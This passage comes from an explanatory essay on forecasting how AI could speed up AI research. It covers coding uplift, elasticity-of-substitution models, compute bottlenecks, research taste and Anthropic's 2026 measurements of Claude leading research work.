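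| Steps past the midpoint | Automated share, 100% ceiling | Speed | Automated share, 105% ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4 | 92% | 13 |
| 3 | 95% | 21 | 100% | no limit from people |
| 4 | 98% | 56 | 100% | no limit from people |

Each step multiplies effective compute by the same factor. METR doesn't know how large that factor is, and its settings allow for anything from 4.5 to 67.

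With a 100% ceiling, the formula simplifies to 1 + e^x, where x is the number of steps, so the part of the speed that AI adds grows 2.7-fold with every step and the curve has no cliff. AI Futures Project's hand calculation of coding uplift also assumes a 100% ceiling. With a 105% ceiling, the speed is nearly the same at first but shoots up between the second and third steps, so a difference of five percentage points in an assumed ceiling determines whether there is a cliff. The real AI Futures Model is less abrupt, because its AI agents need compute and take some time to do the tasks they have taken over.

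Data from the early part of the curve is of limited help. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project says that AI may master nearly all coding tasks at around the same level of ability, or there may be a long tail of tasks it can't do until well after it has mastered most others. The group now uses its estimate of how fast coding uplift is growing to choose between such possibilities. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, also considers it plausible that the last obstacle will be how far people can trust the AI's reasoning and intentions. If those improve more slowly than technical skill, growth in uplift could slow.

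All of these figures describe labour. If compute stays the same, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output by only about 1.6 to 5 times under METR's settings.

It is also easy to overestimate a by treating it as the share of code that AI writes. If AI writes 90% of the code, the formula would then give 10x, but Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. That guess implies that AI would be doing less than half of the work that mattered. For January 2026, METR put a between 25% and 50%, which gives a speed of 1.33 to 2.

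### Shifting towards what AI does well

In practice, people can change how much they do of each remaining task, which the argument so far has held fixed. A team that can produce code without effort can test ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to test. It can also drop chores that were only worth doing when code took a lot of effort to write.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. If coding took a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the standard formula for the overall speed-up is

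[(1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0 nothing can replace anything else, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes k^s, which is the Cobb–Douglas formula. Between the tasks that make up coding, AI Futures Project assumes an elasticity of one third, which METR describes as a small degree of substitution. Applied to research as a whole, the three values give:

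| Coding's share and speed-up | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30 times faster | 1.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 50%, 100 times faster | 2.0 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 80%, free | 5 | 11 | no limit |
| 95%, free | 20 | 89 | no limit |

A little flexibility raises the speedup from 20x to 89x when AI does 95% of the work, but adds little when coding is only half of it. If coding took half of the time, AI 2027's estimate of a 5x speedup from coding 100 times faster would need an elasticity of about 0.7. That is possible, but it is considerably higher than the group later assumed for coding tasks.

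The elasticity of substitution probably varies between kinds of work. Extra code can replace some of the discussion about which experiment to run, but not the result of the experiment. To be cautious, METR assumed no substitution between tasks.

A changing mix of work also makes the speed-up hard to measure. Suppose a researcher used to spend 50 hours on code and 50 on other work, and AI makes coding 10 times faster. With the old mix, the speed-up is 1.8. But the researcher now writes more code, spending 30 hours on it and 70 on other work. By hand, the same output would have taken 300 + 70 = 370 hours, which suggests a speed-up of 3.7. The real speed-up is at least 1.8, because the researcher could have kept the old mix, and at most 3.7, because without AI nobody would have chosen to write that much code.

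Epoch AI ran into this problem when it studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It had language models estimate how long each accepted contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

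### The slope before the superhuman coder

A forecast of when the SC arrives has to account for weaker AI speeding up research before then. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated how long the remaining progress would take at the 2024 pace, then shortened that time by assuming that progress speeds up as AI gets closer to the SC. The speedup rose from the level they expected of agents that could match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, to the SC's multiplier. They expected the RE-Bench agents to make algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. In one illustration, engineers became 50% more productive, but algorithmic progress sped up by only 15% because compute was limited.

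Between these points, the error in their code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, not just the part above 1. In their illustration, the two rules compare as follows:

| Distance covered to the SC | Multiplier as coded | Multiplier as intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both columns start and end at the same values, so the error was easy to miss, but it had a large effect on the date. Suppose the SC is six years away at the 2024 pace, half of the progress comes from software and half from compute, and only the software half speeds up. The SC then arrives in about 3.1 years on the coded curve and about 3.9 on the intended curve. The difference is about nine months, which is also what the authors found in their own model.

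The intended curve has the same shape as the automation curve with a 100% ceiling. It also leaves more of the gain until the end, with the multiplier rising by 5 over the last quarter of the way to the SC, compared with 3.4 on the coded curve. Correcting the error therefore made the SC arrive later and the multiplier rise more steeply just before it.

In the December 2025 model, early AI has even less effect. AI Futures Project attributes half of the difference in early uplift to the error and the other half to the intended rule, which was more optimistic than the new model. In the new model, uplift depends on how many coding tasks AI can do. Together with a correction for diminishing returns, the lower early uplift accounts for about two years of the delay in the superhuman coder's predicted date. The group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when AI 2027 came out.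 In that scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026.

### Diminishing returns

The original timelines model also assumed that an AI that doubled the productivity of software research would double the rate of software progress for as long as people used it. But software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In an extreme example Lifland gave on AXRP, algorithms are already almost as efficient as they can be. Progress would then be very slow even with an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold, because hardly anything would be left to improve.

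In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that each doubling of the total research effort ever spent brings the same amount of progress. Suppose that without AI, a company's yearly research effort and its accumulated total both double every year. AI then makes each year's effort twice what it would have been. If the total starts at 1, it reaches 3 after one year instead of 2 (1.6 doublings instead of 1), and 15 after three years instead of 8 (3.9 doublings instead of 3). After ten years the company has made 11 doublings instead of 10. Under the old assumption it would have made 20.

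So an AI that provides a constant 2x boost doubles the rate of progress at first, but the rate soon falls back almost to normal, and the company keeps a lead of about a year. Progress stays faster than before only if the AI's contribution keeps growing. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the correction delayed the median date of the superhuman coder by 13 months in one version of the timelines model and 8 months in the other.

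AI 2027's separate forecast of what happens after the SC avoids this mistake. It estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divides that time by the speed-up at that stage. Lifland explained on AXRP that both figures refer to the same stage of research, where improvements are equally hard to find for people and for AI. If people would need three years and AI makes them five times as fast, the step takes 0.6 years.

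## Experiment compute as a limit on fast coding

Researchers have to run an experiment to learn from it, and running it takes chips. A laboratory that could write any program instantly would soon have more experiments than its machines could handle, and further improvements in coding would only lengthen the queue. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, considers this the best objection to the idea that AI research could keep speeding itself up without more hardware, but is mostly unconvinced by it. Sceptics argue that AI may find ways to save compute, but that these savings eventually run out. They argue that each further advance then takes more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find, so progress slows down if the stock of chips is fixed.

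*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and leaves research labour out of its equations. Algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and past progress, so a superhuman coder (SC) would have no effect in this model. The paper assumes this partly to keep the mathematics simple. Other forecasters give labour some weight but disagree about how far it can make up for a shortage of chips.

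### The research production function

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, known as a CES function:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is total research effort, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour from people or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without matching extra compute. At σ = 1, the formula is undefined, and the Cobb–Douglas function K^γ × L^(1 − γ) replaces it. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a fixed amount of the other.

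Another equation converts effort into progress:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the company's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. θ is a constant that sets the scale, φ determines how much harder or easier progress gets as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling F doubles the speed of software progress for a given A, and if K and L also both equal 1 for today's company, F is the software progress multiplier.

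The CES function resembles the formula for a researcher's time but has different exponents. A researcher who finishes coding early can spend the saved hours on other tasks, but a company can't turn spare programming ability into chips. At the same elasticity, a shortage of chips therefore slows research more than a shortage of time for other tasks.

Suppose labour grows without limit while K stays at 1. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and F approaches γ^(σ/(σ − 1)). With equal weights of 0.5, this ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). An elasticity of 0.5 gives 2^1, so even infinitely many perfect researchers could only double the speed of progress. Other elasticities give very different ceilings:

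| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

Above 1 there is no ceiling either, and progress speeds up more than in the last row.

Elasticities of 0.71 and 0.83 give ceilings that differ by a factor of more than five, but with 10 times the labour their results differ by only 13%. Measurements from a period when AI gives a modest boost are therefore little help in estimating the ceiling.

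The ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.71, giving compute a weight of 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 20, and a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 2.4. The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling a company's experiment compute doubles the ceiling, as long as its experiments don't get bigger.

### Elasticities from other industries

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, Epoch AI used a value from manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US factories at about 0.7, and Epoch AI argued that a similar value in AI research would make a software-only feedback loop die out early. Davidson calculates that this value would limit progress to about 6 times today's pace. Economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which corresponds to limits of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

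Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these numbers to AI. The underlying data often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could increase labour a thousandfold. The numbers also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or cleverer. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because workers crowd around the same machines when a factory suddenly doubles its staff, but over the years the owners find ways of working that suit the larger number. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

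After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited intellectual labour, Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement about the ceiling itself, so it isn't separate evidence that the ceiling is high. Davidson expects the exact elasticity within that range to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table it seems to matter sooner, since 1,000 times the labour already gives a multiplier of 10 in one case and 32 in the other.

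*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue for a high ceiling on the speedup. Most people would expect an AI company with ordinary chips but much slower and weaker staff to progress much more slowly than a normal company, perhaps by a factor of ten. By symmetry, a company with 200,000 AI researchers, all as good as the best human and 50 times faster, should progress much faster than a normal one. The essay's best guess is about 20 times the normal speed.

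However, the symmetry may not hold. At an elasticity of 0.71 and with equal weights, a company with a fiftieth of the labour would progress 14 times more slowly, but one with 50 times the labour would progress only 3.5 times faster. The same formula gives both results because the normal company starts with its labour and compute roughly in balance, which needn't be a coincidence, since companies choose how much to spend on each.

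A comment under Davidson's post raises a harder problem for low elasticities of substitution between compute and labour. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude, but the labour by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, labour should have become the limit long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. Instead, that share has grown. But the biggest training runs have grown too. If researchers need experiments of nearly that size, each experiment now takes far more compute than it used to, so compute can still be scarce.

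### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tested both possibilities with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use compute in place of labour should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute.

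In the baseline version, K is the amount of research compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that elasticity and with equal weights, 100 times the labour would make progress about 35 times faster, and more labour would raise the speed further without limit.

In their "frontier experiments" version, Whitfill and Wu replace K with the number of experiments near the size of the company's biggest training runs. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute, then multiplying by a factor that reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the factor is 1,000. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, even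 unlimited labour would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these large experiments.

The estimates are so far apart because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace other things, but if they spend a larger share as it gets more expensive, they probably can't replace it.

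Neither version is clearly better. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The frontier version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they applied a ratio from a press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. The same compute figures also appear on both sides of the regression, so its nearly perfect fit is little reassurance.

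Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways, and the gap between the two versions remained, but the baseline estimate was less stable. It fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling would be over 300 times today's speed.

Spending records can't show whether limited compute would stop a rapid acceleration. That depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which the records contain little information about.

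### Asking researchers

A more direct approach is to ask researchers how a change in compute would affect their speed. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median respondent expected 10 times the compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 1.18 times their present speed with 10 times the compute, and 0.6 times with a tenth of it. Individual answers for a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 to 1, where 1 means no slowdown.

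Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's 0.6 to 0.4 because researchers at leading AI companies probably depend more on compute than the people polled. From this they estimated that a thirtieth of the compute would leave 22% of the speed. If automation made researchers work 30 times faster, they would have only a thirtieth of the compute for each day's worth of work, so they would progress at 22% of 30 times the normal speed, or about 7 times as fast as normal. With the poll's 0.6, extrapolated at a constant rate, they would progress about 14 times as fast.

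Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports the survey of five AI company employees that Kokotajlo and Lifland also used. Respondents estimated how fast AI progress would be if they had 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast (900 times the labour), while compute kept growing as it has in recent years. Their answers averaged five times the current pace and ranged from 1.5 to 20 times.

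Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute only half of progress to software, so they double such answers to get the effect on software progress alone. This raises the average to 10, which the CES function gives for 900 times the labour with an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights. The answers from the five well-placed respondents would correspond to elasticities ranging from about 0.6, which implies a low ceiling on the speedup, to slightly more than 1, which implies no ceiling.

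For smaller changes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a simpler rule, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour on the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times faster, or 2 to 5 times faster with Greenblatt's alternative exponents. For staff who work 30 times faster, the rule gives a speedup of 6.5 times, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 7.

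The rule is a Cobb–Douglas function, so it has no ceiling, but progress at 10 times the normal speed would still take about 66 times the labour. Greenblatt intends the rule only for increases of less than about 30 times, and warns that it could be badly wrong beyond that. Within the intended range, a CES function with a low ceiling would give fairly similar results, so the two approaches differ less for an SC than for the much more capable AI that might follow it.

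### Learning more from each chip

The usual reply to the compute objection is that companies would choose research that needs less compute, run smaller experiments and waste less. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold estimate for a superhuman coder already includes these savings.

Davidson adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new training method needs half as much compute for the same result, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the biggest training runs. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these, because the company also uses the improvements to make its biggest models better, which raises the standard for a large experiment.

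Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of the company's compute. Also, over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size were possible. Davidson argues that if such experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it didn't.

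A company may also have several ways to improve its AI, and it needs only one that isn't limited by compute. For example, it could build better scaffolds or have its models generate training data for later ones. The CES function omits this choice because it treats all research as one process with a single elasticity. But research that needs little compute may also have little left to discover, and a company that moved all its researchers to it would use up the easy ideas sooner.

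### Algorithms that need scale

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if they lead to the same conclusions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* collects evidence that they often don't. It measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new one. This gain is about the same at every scale for some improvements, but for others it grows as training runs get larger.

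The gain from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, grows with the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which its gain over the older LSTM design was about 6-fold in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 28-fold at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives a gain of about 91-fold. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was better without revealing the size of its advantage at that scale.

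Small tests could miss other improvements entirely. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data does no better than the earlier rule at around 10^20 operations, but gives a gain of 10-fold or more in the largest runs. There is also evidence that filtering the training data helps small models but can hurt very large ones, so a company that relied on small experiments might adopt a method that made its best model worse.

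*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when training compute grows as it really did, but only 155-fold when compute stays at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. This weakens Davidson's argument from the past decade. Algorithmic progress may have kept up its pace despite the shortage of large experiments because bigger training runs made earlier discoveries more valuable. That source of progress would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

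Forethought points out that scale dependence could also help an AI company. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, a company with today's chips may have many unexplored ideas within reach that no one could have tested in 2017. Past progress at a fixed scale would then be a poor guide to what a large automated research staff could find. The evidence also comes mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows, for which nobody has published comparable measurements. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman note that AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions, and argue for making it public.

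### Erdil's case for a slower course

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the best-known sceptics of a software intelligence explosion. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, is a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil said their main disagreement was over whether to believe in this feedback loop. With a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, AI would have to become many orders of magnitude more efficient at using both before the process died out. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence, and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

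In Erdil's example, the loop would have to produce ten years of progress in six months, 20 times the normal pace. With fixed chips and equal weights, this is possible under the CES function only if the elasticity is above about 0.81. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate is well above that and their frontier estimate is well below it, so Erdil's doubt is reasonable, but the data don't confirm it.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up a lot after that, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both agreed that even a 20% chance of an intelligence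 explosion before 2029 calls for serious planning.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic as some new evidence on the compute limit, since it happened without faster growth in training compute. The speed-up counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but it doesn't test whether there is a ceiling at several times today's pace.

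### A burst that levels off

If experiment compute is a strong limit, better coding speeds up research at first and then does less and less. The size of the effect depends on how well coding can replace other work as well as on how well labour can replace compute. Suppose coding took half of research time before AI. A pessimistic case has an elasticity of 1/3 between coding and other work, and 0.71 between labour and compute with equal weights. An optimistic case uses Cobb–Douglas for the researchers' time and Greenblatt's rule for the effect of their labour. Software progress then speeds up as follows:

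| Speed of coding | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 times faster | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 times faster | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Instant | 1.6 | no limit |

In the pessimistic case, most of the gain in research speed comes before coding is 10 times faster, so a company would notice little when its AI became a superhuman coder. In the optimistic case, going from 10 to 100 times faster still nearly doubles the pace of research, so the company might notice the change. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold speed-up is higher than the result in either case when coding is 100 times faster, because they expect companies to reorganise their research around code that is easy to produce.

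Even a large speed-up would fade unless research effort kept growing, because diminishing returns would bring the pace back towards normal. Once coding takes almost no time, making it faster can't add much to that effort. In the pessimistic case, if a company's coding were already 100 times faster, doubling its coding speed would speed up software progress by only about 1%, while doubling its experiment compute would speed it up by nearly half.

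## Research taste once coding is automated

When faster coding no longer helps much, a company can still make faster progress with the same chips by choosing better experiments. If researchers learned twice as much from each experiment, they would progress twice as fast. The effect of automating coding therefore depends heavily on whether AI acquires research taste at about the same time as coding skill or only years later.

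### The value of choosing well

Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, higher than the 4 times they had guessed. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves about 1.9 for all other skills.

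Real companies already employ some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that raising an actual staff to the level of its best member would capture half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.5. The same adjustment reduces the 3.25 for choosing experiments to 1.8. In the earlier pessimistic case, instant coding speeds up software progress only 1.6 times, so giving everyone excellent taste would help slightly more than automating all the coding. In the optimistic case, making coding 100 times faster speeds up progress 3.5 times, about twice as much as better taste would. Both comparisons are rough because the survey collected eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

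Taste may also have much more room for improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could outperform the best people by a factor of at least 1,000 just by choosing better experiments. They see no sharply diminishing returns among the best human researchers, and no reason to think that people are close to the limit. These are fair reasons to expect a lot of room, but they don't support any particular number.

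The AI Futures Model measures research taste by how much value a company gets from each experiment. Better taste still helps when the company's chips are fully in use, whereas better coding hardly does. If each experiment became twice as valuable, Lifland's limit of about 15 times for unlimited coding labour would rise to about 30 times. This is why taste replaces coding as the main driver of progress once an automated coder (AC) exists.

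In the model, the time between the AC and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on three quantities: the speed-up from automated coding, the taste AI already has when the AC arrives, and the rate at which its taste improves as the company puts more into research. If AI's taste is already close to the best researcher's, the wait is short even if the speed-up is small.

### Why coding is easier to train

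AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A computer can score code by running tests. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is less well defined. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that models can learn from a huge amount of existing code, and that developers can easily generate more because they can check whether it works.

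Researchers rarely get feedback on their choice of what to study that is as clear as the result of a software test. An experiment may take a week and many chips, and its result doesn't show what they would have learned from the experiments they passed over. A good choice can fail through bad luck, and it may take years to find out whether a result mattered to the field. A team that does one small training run a week gets about 50 results a year, whereas a computer can run a short set of tests thousands of times a day.

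Developers can turn some research judgement into tasks with known answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest having a model predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or improve on the best published result on a problem. A model whose training data ends six months ago could also try to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. But this last task would reward the model for guessing what researchers pursued, which may not be what would have taught them the most.

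Coding also has parts that tests can't check. An AI that replaces a programmer must write secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge had in mind. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that whatever method taught a superhuman coder (SC) to do this might, with some extra tinkering, teach research as well. So the gap between coding and research depends partly on how much the coding milestone requires. An AI that could replace a company's best programmers has already learned a good deal from unclear feedback, while one that passes every test but writes code nobody can maintain may be far from having research taste.

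### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guess is that the first superhuman coder would choose experiments about as well as a researcher at the company's 25th percentile. To estimate the time from there to a superhuman AI researcher, they first ask how long it would take if people did all the research, with a fixed number of researchers and chips. They distinguish four cases by what the superhuman coder still lacks.

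The first three columns below give their cases, odds and central estimates, with 80% ranges in brackets. The last two columns convert the central estimates into calendar time. The first of these uses a software progress multiplier that rises from 5 to 25 on the way to the SAR, as AI 2027 assumes, and the second uses a multiplier that stays at 2.

| What the first SC lacks | Chance | Time with people only | Time at 5x rising to 25x | Time at 2x |
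|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None | None | None |
| Training environments for research skills | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | 2.4 months | 1 year |
| Such environments, and enough compute to use them | 30% | 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| A scientific advance | 30% | 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months | 2.5 years |

The superhuman coder might already have almost everything it needs for research, because skills learned in coding carry over. Alternatively, great engineers and great scientists may plan their work and notice that they are stuck in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know. If so, an AI that had mastered engineering would need little more than the scientist's knowledge.

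If training environments are the only thing missing, engineers have to design, build and test them. In one such environment, the AI might manage a team of superhuman coders replicating a published paper. The work takes longer if the environments also need much more compute, for instance because large teams of agents must carry out projects that would take people years. If its stock of chips is fixed, the company would first have to find algorithms efficient enough to run this training on them.

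A scientific advance would be necessary if the SC's basic design or training method prevented it from acquiring research taste. For instance, research requires learning from very few examples, which coding may not. Or training may not work without a clear signal of whether each attempt succeeded. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such problems to take years but not decades to solve, because the field overcame many similar barriers in the past decade, for example in game-playing AI.

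Combining the cases, they estimate a 15% chance of no delay and otherwise a median of four years of purely human research, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. In their simulation, help from the superhuman coder shortens this to a median of about four months, with a 90th percentile of just under a year. FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of about six and a half months.

The short calendar time depends on applying the same multiplier to every case, which is questionable. If the SC lacks only training environments, the remaining work is largely programming, and a superhuman coder might speed it up more than fivefold. If research needs a new scientific idea, the SC has to help with the kind of work it is worst at, and even a multiplier of 2 might be too high. The easy cases would then take less time than in the simulation, and the hard ones more.

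The odds also assume that the SC arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles that could prevent a SAR in 2027 would also have prevented an SC, so an early SC would suggest that few remain. This argument is less convincing if the early SC gained its skill mainly by training on tasks that computers can check, because a lack of clear feedback would then have held back research skill much more than coding skill.

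### Research led by AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company's automation scale has a higher level, level 5, but it placed none of its work there.

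Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the measure distinguishes collaborating with people from leading because AI that leads starts to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a percentage of the work doesn't show how consequential the decisions were. An AI rater may also credit Claude with a choice that people had already made in a meeting.

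Anthropic's earlier essay *When AI builds itself* described setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. Claude could therefore lead 26% of the work while people still made every decision about direction. On a logistic curve, a share that rose from 1% to 26% in six months would reach about 92% after another six, in February 2027, and the remaining 8% could still include all the decisions about what to study.

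Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that delayed the investigation. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the proposals of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

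Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that someone else had decided was worth doing.

In an experiment published in April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom, asking them to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had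 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents chose good experiments when they had a score to improve, but the study couldn't test whether they would have found a worthwhile problem on their own.

AI has done worse where people have to judge the result. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a normal part of AI research, and that METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular work from Epoch AI, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65% on average, a big improvement on an earlier, smaller trial in which AI failed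 every task. But the average also includes work such as graphic design, so it is weak evidence about research taste.

### How wide the gap is

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

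In a reply to Anthropic's 26% estimate, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is different from automating the process they belong to. In his view, AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. People still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to describe, and their speed limits the whole process. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects the same in research if AI comes to lead nearly all research tasks.

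Narayanan also worries that researchers who all rely on the same few models will end up with similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field as a whole learns less. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that shared blind spots of this kind could reduce speed by 20% with SCs and by 70% with SARs, which also choose what the company studies.

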